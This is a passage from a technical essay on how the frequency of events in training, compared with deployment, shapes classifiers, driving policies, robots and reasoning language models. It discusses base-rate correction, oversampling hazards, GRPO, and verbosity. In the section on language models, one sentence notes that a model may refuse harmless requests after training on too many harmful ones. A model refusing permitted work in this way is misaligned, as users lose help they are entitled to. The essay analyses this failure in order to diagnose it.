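These guarantees don't cover every method. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an algorithm that always picks a certain option if there is any chance that it is the best one. A tiny change in the assumed frequencies that raised this chance from zero to slightly above zero would completely change what the algorithm does.

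### The same correction in classification

Researchers who build classifiers have known this arithmetic for decades. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how the probability that an example is positive should change when the *base rate*, the share of positive examples in the population, changes and nothing else does. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

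$$\text{deployment odds}=\text{training odds}\times\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

For the van the factor is about 1/11,000. It turns the training column of the table into the deployment column, apart from the last row, where certainty stays certainty. Saerens and colleagues give the version for any number of classes. If a classifier trained with class shares $q_i$ assigns probability $g_i(x)$ to class $i$ for an input $x$, the corrected probability is

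$$\frac{(p_i/q_i)\,g_i(x)}{\sum_j (p_j/q_j)\,g_j(x)}.$$

The ratio $p_i/q_i$ is the importance weight from the opening section. Here it corrects a finished classifier instead of its training data. According to the statistics blog notstatschat (2025), the correction changes only the intercept of a logistic regression that fits the data well, or equivalently the threshold for a positive decision. According to the same post, new medical tests often fail in the general population after doing well in case-control studies, where researchers recruit sick and healthy people in convenient proportions.

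Saerens and colleagues tested their formula on artificial data with 20 features and two classes. They trained small neural networks on 500 examples of each class and then applied them to test sets with other proportions. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test set, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. When the first class made up 40% to 60%, the correction made almost no difference, so a moderate mismatch did little harm here too.

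They also proposed a way to estimate unknown deployment shares from unlabelled cases. It corrects the classifier's outputs using a guess at the shares, averages the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeats. When the true share was 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%. The classifier still reached 93.6% accuracy using this estimate, but an error like that would make the estimate useless for a child who appears once in 100,000 vans.

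Both proofs assume that examples within each class look the same in training and deployment. If the developers had put most of the simulated children behind white vans, white paint would have become evidence of a child, and no single factor would correct for that.

Elkan's second theorem shows how to account for costs by changing the class frequencies in the training data. Many learning methods produce a classifier that picks the more probable class, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A developer who needs a threshold of 0.001 can get it from such a method by keeping one in every 999 negative training examples. In a training set of vans at their deployment frequency, this raises the share with a child to about 1%, and the classifier will then brake at the right times. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually includes the collision cost already, so a developer who also rebalances because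 collisions are terrible counts that cost twice.

A policy is harder to correct after training than a classifier is. If a car has one component that estimates the probability of a child and another that applies the cost rule, engineers can multiply the estimated odds by 1/11,000 without changing either component. A network that maps camera images directly to brake pressure may output "brake" both when the odds of a child are 0.0022 and when they are 22. Engineers can't tell from that output which of the two cases should now become "pass", so they have to make the correction during training.

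### Why frequency can matter for visible events

The derivation compares the best possible policies, but training finds an approximation, and its quality can depend on frequency even if nothing is hidden. Suppose a car does everything right except that it fails to brake for a child in plain view. It loses 1,000 at one van in 100,000, or 0.01 per van on average, so a training algorithm that gets within 0.01 of the best average could produce this car. In general, an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon/p$ in a situation with frequency $p$. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues distinguish a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on average from one that is within $\varepsilon$ in every setting.

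*Shift Happens* (2021) makes the corresponding point that covariate shift can make a classifier do worse if it falls short of the best possible classifier. Recent experiments on such shortfalls study classifiers and language models more than policies, and they test exceptions to the condition rather than the condition itself. The condition follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps, so anyone who disputes it would have to dispute its assumptions.

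When a network is too small to fit every case, the weight given to each case affects which ones it gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, illustrate this with a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. The line has to miss some of the points, and it will miss the ones that count least. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated one of their experiments on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, could not separate the crescents. When one class counted ten times as much as the other, the boundary moved so that fewer of that class's points were misclassified, and it stayed there after 10,000 passes through the data. A neural network with 64 hidden units separated the crescents completely,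 whichever class counted more. Vo's project is small, but its result matches the theory.

Larger networks can also run out of capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences about these people, such as one giving a person's birthplace. The prompt names both the person and the fact wanted, so nothing is hidden from the model. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the training text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to 30% and jumped to 80% accuracy at 40%.

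Training for much longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, and both still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity reduces its average error most by storing whatever saves the most error per unit of capacity, which is web text until the biographies are common enough. With the same data, larger models passed the threshold at smaller shares. The researchers found a similar jump when the rare material taught models to calculate the slope between two points, so the effect isn't limited to memorising facts.

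For a driving policy, this would mean that a small change in frequency could determine whether the network learns a visible event at all. This is an extrapolation, because the language models were learning to predict text, not to act or earn rewards, and shares of 10% to 40% are far higher than the frequency of a child behind a van.

Elkan describes an older case with a similar outcome. Standard programs for building decision trees simplify, or prune, the finished tree. When all classes but one were rare, the widely used program C4.5 often pruned the tree to a single node that assigned every example to the common class. The full tree may have classified the rare cases correctly before the program removed their branches.

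**Training that ends too soon.** Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart, using 5,000 training images of each. They weighted errors on one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the networks strongly favoured the class with the larger weight. This preference shrank with more training, and after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of "dog" answers had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

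The likely reason is that a large network can eventually get every training image right, so it no longer has to trade one class against the other. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the effect. Developers often stop training long before the importance weights lose their influence. When Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the answers under the most extreme importance weights took more than 100 passes to settle, while three or four passes are usual. Penalising large network weights, a common form of regularisation, also preserved part of the importance weights' influence.

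Byrd and Lipton mostly changed how much each image counted, whereas a driving simulator's sampler changes which situations occur. When they instead deleted images of one class, the networks permanently favoured the other class, and reweighting the errors did not undo this. A sampler that rarely draws an event may do similar damage, because the policy sees few distinct examples of that event.

The experiments also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of images. Even when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, the weights had little effect, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels one by one. A policy that trains on fresh random draws can't memorise which van hides a child, so the frequency of hidden children keeps affecting the policy however long training lasts. A policy that trains on a small library of recorded streets might memorise which vans hide children.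 It would then brake at the right vans in the library but learn little about how to treat an unfamiliar one.

In *BlinkMimic*, a humanoid robot mastered its hardest movement only when it practised that movement alone. It may have failed when training on all 40 movements because it practised the hardest one too little, or because its network was too small to learn them all. Developers can tell which by training the same network for longer and, in a separate run, training a larger network on the same mixture. Longer training should fix a shortage of practice, but Gu and colleagues found that it did almost nothing for models that lacked capacity.

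**Poor estimates for rare states.** A policy improves by learning which action works better in each situation, but after only a few attempts the worse action can look better. Suppose a mattress lies on the motorway in full view. Swerving ends in a crash 10% of the time, and braking in a lane of fast traffic does so 20% of the time. If the car has tried each action ten times, there is a 38% chance that swerving will have caused at least as many crashes as braking. With a thousand attempts at each, the car would almost certainly find the better action. The frequency of mattresses affects how soon the car can learn which action is better, but doesn't change which one is.

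There is little direct experimental evidence for this route. The closest result comes from the black-ice task. On tracks with 40% ice, cars trained at the natural ice frequency earned an average return of 75, while cars that a curriculum had shown more ice earned 195. Both groups did equally well at deployment frequencies. The gap could come from better estimates of what works on ice or from more practice driving on it. The ice was also invisible, so the experiment provides little evidence about events the policy can see. A cleaner test would be to paint the ice a bright colour, train one group of cars at the natural frequency and another with extra ice, and compare how accurately each group predicts its own returns on icy stretches.

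## Recognising the failure in driving and robotics

A car trained on too many hidden hazards is slow where it can't observe whether there is a hazard. It brakes at empty crossings, creeps past parked vans and waits at the end of a slip road for a gap that it estimates is safe. On the slip road, the car can't observe whether the driver coming up behind will let it in or speed up to close the gap. If half the drivers in training closed the gap, waiting may have been the best policy in training, even though most real drivers would let the car in.

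Where and when the car slows down helps to identify the cause. With a sampling fault, the car should drive at normal speed wherever it can see the way is clear. If it is slow on an empty road in good light, the reward is a more likely cause, perhaps because it gives too little credit for progress. If the car brakes far too early for a child in plain view, engineers should first check the simulated brakes. These signs aren't perfectly reliable, because one network controls the car everywhere, so caution learned near vans can spread to places that look similar.

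A car that trained on too few hazards drives well on ordinary trips and fails in unusual situations. If the hazard is hidden, the car consistently takes too much risk, such as passing every van too fast, though this nearly always ends without an accident. If the hazard is visible, the car is more likely to brake late or swerve off the road, because it has had little practice. Training on too few hazards is harder to notice than training on too many, which causes needless braking that annoys passengers on every trip. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 trips may not come up in a month of test drives.

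### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe both errors in the models that predict what other road users will do. If a model overestimates the probability of dangerous behaviour, the car drives too cautiously, and if it underestimates that probability, the car fails unexpectedly. Liu and Feng put the probability of such behaviour at around one in a million, so even a small absolute error matters. A model that is wrong by only one in 100,000 could make dangerous behaviour seem eleven times as common as it is. They argue for this claim but don't test it.

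The "curse" itself is a problem of learning. At each training step, the algorithm estimates from a batch of samples how to adjust the network. Let $X$ be the adjustment that one sample suggests, and let $B$ be the set of safety-critical events, which make up a share $\rho$ of all samples. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the adjustment on average. In that case, the algorithm can replace every ordinary sample's contribution with zero without changing the average. If the typical size of $X$ is also the same for both kinds of event, the variance falls at least in proportion to $\rho$:

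$$\mathrm{Var}(X\cdot \mathbb{1}_B)\;\le\;\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million, an algorithm that keeps the ordinary samples' contributions needs at least a million times as many samples as one that drops them to get an equally precise estimate. Liu and Feng add that $B$ has to include near misses as well as crashes, because the car also needs to learn which actions prevented a crash.

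The first assumption fails for the child behind the van. Suppose the car already passes vans at the best speed for real streets. The rare child pushes the policy towards driving more slowly, and the many vans with no child behind them push it towards driving faster. These effects cancel out, so ordinary driving does contribute something on average. If developers drop the vans with no child, only the push to slow down remains, and the car learns to drive too slowly. The theorem gives a good reason to oversample rare events, but its assumption excludes the cases where oversampling makes a car too cautious.

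### Rebalancing recorded driving

Recorded driving has the opposite imbalance. In *FlowDrive*, Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to imitate human drivers in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. They report that a million sampled scenes might include about 350,000 in which the car is stationary and only about one in which it changes lane with another vehicle ahead.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of rebalancing the training scenes. The first used nuPlan's own labels, such as merging or stopping at a light, and drew scenes with rarer labels more often. The second instead sorted the scenes into 20 clusters by the path the human driver took next, and drew scenes from rare clusters more often. They then tested the planners in simulated traffic that reacted to the car, and scored them from 0 to 100 on safety, progress and comfort combined. The planner scored 81.9 without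 rebalancing, 80.1 with rebalancing by label and 85.4 with rebalancing by path.

Rebalancing by label probably failed because it left the movements unbalanced. It only slightly reduced the share of stationary paths and increased the share of some other paths that were already common. A developer who corrects frequencies therefore has to choose the right kind of event to count.

The results for each situation fit the signs of undersampling. Before rebalancing, the planner scored 96.9 when stopping behind another vehicle but 67.8 when starting a left turn. Rebalancing by path raised the left-turn score to 76.3 and raised the score for waiting while a pedestrian crosses from 75.1 to 80.2. The score for following another vehicle in lane fell from 86.3 to 81.2, but that situation had only 15 test scenes.

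This experiment isolated the effect of frequency because Wang and colleagues kept the recordings and the network the same and changed only how often they drew each scene. The same rebalancing also raised the score of another team's planner from 82.4 to 84.9. But the test set contained roughly 100 scenes of most types, so it was much more balanced than real driving. Part of the gain may have come from making the training mixture more like the test mixture, so the gain on real roads could be smaller. The planner could see the surrounding traffic and its route, so the gain probably came from better practice at handling events it could see rather than better guesses about hidden ones.

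### Training under constant attack

Adversarial training deliberately makes hazards common by having a second program try to crash another simulated vehicle into the car that is learning. If no driver could have avoided the crash, every action earns about the same large penalty, so the policy can't learn which action is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that the policy can then become overly cautious.

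To prevent this, they trained the attacking program to favour attacks that a rule-based expert driver could survive. The expert had access to the other vehicles' future paths. They also trained a second network to predict which scenes the current policy would fail in, and sampled those scenes more often. Their experiments used nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 382 for training and 98 for testing.

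| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Avoidable attacks, scenes drawn at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Avoidable attacks, scenes chosen by fixed measures of complexity and risk | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
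| Avoidable attacks, scenes chosen by past performance | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Avoidable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

These results don't show the over-caution that Mei and colleagues warn about. The car that trained against unrestricted attacks completed more of its route than the car that trained on recorded traffic, even in runs without attacks. Route completion could hide some caution, because a car that crashes less may get further even if it drives more slowly. Average speed in the runs without a crash would be a better test. The unrestricted attacks may also have been too mild to cause over-caution, since the expert could survive about 96% of them.

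The fourth row shows the closest thing to over-caution. Choosing scenes by fixed measures of complexity and risk, rather than at random, barely changed the crash rate in ordinary traffic, but the car completed 3.4 percentage points less of its route. The difference is weak evidence of over-caution because the standard deviation across training runs was 2.4 points for that method.

An attack changes what the other driver does as well as how often something dangerous happens, so the first three rows don't isolate the effect of frequency. The last four rows come closer, because those methods used the same attacking program and differed in how they chose scenes. But the program tailored its attacks to each policy, so the cars didn't all train on the same events.

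The last row also suggests that frequent attacks don't always make a car timid. In that method, the chance that an episode included a newly generated attack rose to 90% by the middle of training, yet the car completed more of its route in ordinary traffic than any other. A plausible reason is that the car has time to see an avoidable attack coming, so it can learn to react to the attack itself instead of slowing down in case one comes.

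### Training on the hardest scenes

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an older study, shows clearer signs of a trade-off. The researchers trained driving policies on ten-second segments recorded in San Francisco. A classifier rated each segment by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in it. The researchers compared training on 6.4 million segments of all kinds with training on the hardest tenth and the hardest hundredth of a separate collection.

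The table gives their results for plain imitation and for a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. Progress, measured on the test set of all segments, is the distance the policy covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
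| Imitation | All | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98.1% |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 94.1% |
| Combined | All | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95.3% |
| Combined | Hardest 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| Combined | Hardest 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75.0% |

Training on the hardest tenth reduced failures on both the hard segments and the full test set. This is good evidence for training a policy on a higher proportion of difficult scenes than it will meet in use. But the combined method also covered less distance, as an over-cautious car would. Its progress varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 8.6 points for all segments and 17.2 points for the hardest hundredth, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The two other methods that Lu and colleagues tested also made less progress when trained on the hardest tenth, which makes chance a less likely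 explanation.

The reward probably contributed to the loss. It penalised the car for coming too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road and gave it nothing for moving forward, so only the imitation part of training encouraged progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car covered significantly more distance without a large increase in failures. A developer who sees a car slow down after training on hard scenes should therefore check the reward as well as the sampler.

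The comparison changed more than frequency. The hardest tenth contained 400,000 segments, one sixteenth as many as the full training set, and came from recordings made at a different time. Having less data usually makes a policy worse, so the smaller dataset is unlikely to explain why failures fell. It could explain why they rose again with the hardest hundredth, which had only 40,000 segments. To separate the effect of frequency from that of dataset size, researchers would have to train a policy on a random sample of 400,000 segments from the same period as the hardest tenth.

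The simulation could also record excessive caution as a collision, so someone who looked only at the collision count might conclude that the car wasn't cautious enough. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car, so a car that drove more slowly than the human had could be hit from behind. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a policy trained only by reinforcement learning slowed down in an intersection and was hit this way. They also sorted a sample of failures by type. Of the combined method's 40 failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for a second imitation method.

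Later work suggests that the order of the scenes matters as well as their difficulty. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy on each of several mixtures of training scenes, kept the mixtures that produced the best drivers, and used the trained policies as starting points for the next round. They then extracted a fixed sequence of six stages from the selected mixtures. It starts with dense traffic, moves through smooth driving, fast interactions and difficult road layouts, and ends with two stages of slower or calmer traffic.

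They compared this sequence with three other methods, training each for 300,000 steps in five runs. On 100 Waymo test scenes, the policy completed 79.6% after training on recorded traffic, 81.0% with a curriculum from easy to hard, 81.6% with adversarial attacks and 85.4% with the six stages. On test scenes from a second dataset, nuScenes, the figures were 65.5%, 66.5%, 66.5% and 69.2%, in the same order. The search that produced the six stages took another 3 million training steps and used other nuScenes scenes to choose them, which may have given the six stages some advantage.

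All four methods started from the same 400 recorded scenes and used the same learning algorithm, so this comparison is more controlled than the one by Lu and colleagues. It still doesn't fully isolate the effect of frequency, because only some methods added computer-generated variants of the scenes.

Ye and colleagues also give an example in which more dangerous training didn't make the car more cautious. They trained three copies of one policy on different mixtures and tested them in the same scene. The copy trained in the densest traffic, with the smallest gaps, drove into a narrow gap and crashed. The copy trained in calm traffic slowed earlier and finished the route. This is only one scene, and the researchers don't claim to know which feature of the training caused the difference. But the result is a reason to measure how a policy drives before deciding that the sampler drew too many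 hazards.

### A search drone and a firefighting coordinator

The frequencies that matter to a robot can also be those of object locations and counts. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (van Essen, van Henten and Kootstra, 2025) trained a drone to find weeds without flying over the whole field. The simulator placed about 100 objects in about five clusters in each field, varying both numbers between fields. The drone earned 1 point for each object it found and lost 0.125 points for each step it flew.

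The drone can't observe how many objects are still to be found. Flying on is worthwhile only if it expects to find at least one object in about eight steps, and that expectation depends on the fields it trained on. The drone would tend to land too early if real fields had more clusters than the simulated ones, and to search for too long if they had fewer. In one of the test flights on real field data, the drone did land after finding only one cluster.

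In fully simulated fields, the drone found 85% of the objects on average. The researchers then replaced only the simulated positions with the measured positions of plastic plants clustered in a real grass field, and the share fell to 81%. A planner that flew over the whole field found 98% of the objects in the simulated layouts and 99% in the real ones, so the real layouts weren't harder to search in general. The small drop is consistent with a mismatch in object placement, but it could also be chance, because the standard deviation was 8 points and the 28 test fields came from only seven layouts, each used in four orientations.

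In this test, van Essen and colleagues isolated object placement during evaluation but didn't vary it during training. A full swap test would need a second drone trained on layouts like the real ones.

A much larger loss came from the rough map that the drone received before each flight. In simulation, the map showed about 26% of the objects in the right place. In two real flights, it showed 5% and 0%, and the drone found 73% and 23% of the objects. When the researchers gave the simulated drone the map from the second flight, the share it found fell from 83% to 35%. The fault lies partly in the sampler, which could have drawn nearly useless maps more often. It also lies partly in the simulator, which could only place false marks independently of one another, while many of the false marks on the real maps lay along a row of trees.

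Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, studied the extreme case in which a situation never occurs in training. They trained policies called coordinators to assign tactics to a fleet of firefighting aircraft in a simulated wildfire. A coordinator trained only in a forgiving scenario did no better than random tactics in a more demanding one, while a coordinator trained only in the demanding scenario kept most of its advantage in the forgiving one. Like the results on hard driving scenes, this supports practice on hard cases.

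The researchers also trained a coordinator on both scenarios with the same total amount of training. In each scenario, it performed as well as the coordinator trained only on that scenario. The fleet and the available tactics stayed the same, which isolated the effect of the choice of training scenarios fairly well. The comparison doesn't show how performance changes as the share of one scenario changes gradually.

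In their earlier work, the fire had always started at the same point. This time they varied it. After further tests with different ignition points, weather and training schedules, they concluded that the variety of conditions in training affects how a coordinator performs later. The coordinators had perfect, real-time information about the fire, so the one trained on both scenarios could probably tell them apart and didn't need to compromise between them.

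## Recognising the failure in language models

A language model can get a simple sum right and still write two pages about it. Such answers waste the user's time and the operator's computing power, and one possible cause is a training mixture with too few easy questions. Similarly, a model may refuse harmless requests because harmful ones were too common in its training.

### Why easy problems drop out of training

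Many current models learn to reason by training on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Each episode is one response, in which the model writes out its working and a final answer as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem, often 8 or 16. It then computes an *advantage* for each response $i$ from its reward $R_i$:

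$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes a response's tokens more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore often remove problems that the model always solves, to avoid generating responses that have no effect.

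Even if a developer removes no problems, the model trains on a harder mixture than the list of problems suggests, because an event's share of the updates is what matters, as with the robot in *BlinkMimic*. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that if $k$ of $N$ responses are right, each right one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$, so the advantages of the right responses add up to $\sqrt{k(N-k)}$. In a group of 16 responses, that total is 8 for a problem the model solves half the time, 3.9 for one it solves 15 times out of 16, and 0 for one it always solves.

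Users presumably still ask easy questions, so these are more common in deployment than in training. By the condition on hidden factors, this mismatch shouldn't change the best policy much, because a model can usually tell from the question how hard it is. But the reward is 1 whether a right answer takes 50 tokens or 5,000, so it doesn't favour any particular length for an easy answer, and habits learned on harder problems can determine the length. Wordiness is therefore partly a fault of the reward, even where the mismatch contributes to it.

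### Training with more easy problems

In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue that removing easy problems from training makes models wordy, because the remaining problems need long solutions and the model learns to associate length with reward. They tested the remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters that already reasoned at length.

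Bounhar and colleagues first had the model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. It solved most of them either every time or never. They removed the problems it always solved, kept those it never solved, and gave moderately easy problems a larger share of the dataset than usual. They then trained the model with GRPO for 1,050 steps, with no penalty for length. In a second stage of 255 steps, they trained it on 14,500 harder problems, roughly in order of difficulty. In both stages, they cut off responses at about 16,000 tokens.

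The table compares the starting model with the model after each stage. In these tests, responses could run to 42,000 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy: start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Mean tokens: start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, competition problems | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard, Olympiad problems | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 |
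| MATH-500, mixed mathematics | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus, school word problems | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 38.6% | 39.9% | 39.5% | 2,074 | 2,013 | 1,950 |
| Average | 61.7% | 63.9% | 68.6% | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |

The final model's responses were on average half as long as the starting model's, and it lost little accuracy. Its drop on AIME25 from 73.3% to 70.0% is one problem out of 30. Average accuracy rose only because of the Olympiad problems, and without them it fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. The starting model's responses to the Olympiad problems averaged nearly 30,000 tokens, so it probably often reached the length limit before it could answer.

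These results don't establish that the easy problems caused the shortening. Bounhar and colleagues compared the trained model with the starting model, not with a copy trained on the usual harder mixture. The 16,000-token limit could have shortened the responses by itself, because a response cut off at the limit has no final answer and receives no reward. More than 15% of responses hit the limit early in training.

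The limit also explains two patterns in the table better than the easy problems do. Responses became shorter on all six tests during the second stage, when the training problems were harder. Responses to the school word problems, the easiest mathematics in the table, became 19% longer during the stage that favoured easy problems. When training ended, they were still 6% longer than at the start. This training would not have helped a user who wants short answers to easy sums, though responses to the somewhat harder MATH-500 problems became 42% shorter.

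### Longer answers to problems already solved

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, measured the symptom by tracking the length of a model's responses to questions for which every response in the group was right at the start of training. Responses to such questions have zero advantage under GRPO, so they don't push the model to write more. The responses still grew longer, on both training and test questions. They also grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies worked solutions and receives no reward.

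As responses grew longer, words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more common. This happened even on questions the model always solved, though the increase was larger on those it solved less than 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to doubt itself on hard questions, where this helps, and carries the habit over to easy ones. They measured the growth in length and in these words, but the carry-over is an interpretation. To test it, researchers could train copies of the model on different shares of hard problems and compare how the copies respond to easy ones.

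Their remedy gives problems the model always solves some influence on training again. If all responses in a group are right, the program shortens any that are more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, cutting them off at that limit. A shortened response usually loses its final answer and therefore its reward, so the rewards in the group differ and the model can learn from them. The program cut fewer than 0.5% of responses.

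Wu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Its responses to the AIME-24 competition problems averaged 15,498 tokens before training and 5,151 after training with the full method. When they left out the step that cuts unusually long responses, the average after training was 6,879. Most of the shortening therefore didn't depend on that step, and the token limit is a likely cause. This also makes the 16,000-token limit a more plausible explanation for the results of Bounhar and colleagues.

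### What easy, medium and hard problems teach

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on problems of different difficulty. The researchers had two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempt each problem eight times, grouped the problems by success rate, and trained copies of the models on each group. Medium problems improved the models most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset, so including the hard problems worsened the results.

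The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside the models. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can label. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for answering directly and for basic calculation, and weakened features for deliberate reasoning. Hard problems activated reasoning features but weakened those for calculation. Medium problems strengthened both kinds.

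This fits the idea that a model trained without easy problems loses the habit of answering directly. However, the labels are interpretations, and a stronger reasoning feature needn't make a response longer. Hard problems can also teach the opposite habit. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no working, and the checking program rewarded the guess because it happened to be right. When the researchers trained the model on one hard problem at a time, some problems raised its later accuracy and others lowered it below that of the untrained model.

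### The rival explanation: a bias in the loss

The *loss* is the quantity that the training algorithm reduces at each step, and it determines how much each token counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a detail of GRPO's loss makes responses longer. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token has a weight of

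$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1. In a response of 100 tokens, each token has a weight of −0.01. In one of 10,000 tokens, each has a weight of only −0.0001. Long wrong responses therefore get a weaker correction per token than short ones. For right responses, the same division favours short ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions on questions from the same dataset. Responses kept growing under GRPO even after the reward had nearly levelled off. They grew much less under Dr. GRPO, and wrong responses on the test problems were considerably shorter. The loss therefore caused part of the growth, though responses still became longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

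Dividing by the standard deviation also affects frequency. Without the division, if $k$ of the $N$ responses in a group are right, their advantages add up to $k(N-k)/N$. In a group of 16, a problem the model solves 15 times then has about 23% of the influence of one it solves eight times. With the division, it has 48%. GRPO's formula therefore about doubles the relative weight of problems the model solves almost always or almost never. Switching to Dr. GRPO changes the effective mixture of problems as well as the treatment of length.

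Long wrong responses aren't enough to identify a loss bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones during GRPO training of a small Qwen3 model. But Fatemi and colleagues found the same pattern in models with and without reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, for example, Phi-4 averaged 1,107 tokens when wrong and 529 when right. Harder problems probably require longer working and cause more mistakes.

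The bias also doesn't easily explain the growth that Wu and colleagues measured. A model gets nearly all easy questions right, and among right responses the division by length favours short ones. If every response in a group is right, the advantages are zero and the division has no effect. Longer responses to always-solved questions must therefore come from what the model learns elsewhere, perhaps including from long wrong responses to hard problems. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use GRPO's loss, so the bias can't explain the growth there, although copying long solutions could.

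### Experiments that separate the two

To separate the explanations, researchers have to change either the loss or the problems while keeping the other the same. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, made both comparisons with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text. When only the loss changed, responses became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a related algorithm. Both algorithms divide by length, but GSPO discards the update for a whole response if it would change the model too much, and in practice it discarded more wrong responses than right ones. Right responses then dominated the updates, and dividing by length favours shorter right responses.

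Liu, Yin and colleagues then kept GSPO and changed the training data. When they trained on ViRL39K, which contains science and social-science questions with many charts and diagrams, responses became much shorter. When they also included mathematics questions from DAPO-MATH-17K, responses became longer. They attribute this to the mathematics requiring more complex reasoning. But the two datasets also differ in subject and form, so the experiment shows that data can change whether responses get shorter or longer, but not that difficulty is the reason.

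Fatemi and colleagues offer a way to combine the explanations. They mainly studied an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, which uses a second network to predict the reward. Let $R$ be the final reward minus the prediction just before the end, $T$ the length of the response, and $\lambda$ a setting below 1 that controls how far back the algorithm passes credit for the reward. If the predictions change little from token to token, the average loss is roughly proportional to

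$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

If the response is wrong, $R$ is negative and the loss is positive, so a longer response makes the loss smaller. If the response is right, the loss is negative, and a shorter response makes it more negative. Because training minimises the loss, failures push responses to become longer and successes push them to become shorter. The share of problems on which the model fails determines which push is stronger.

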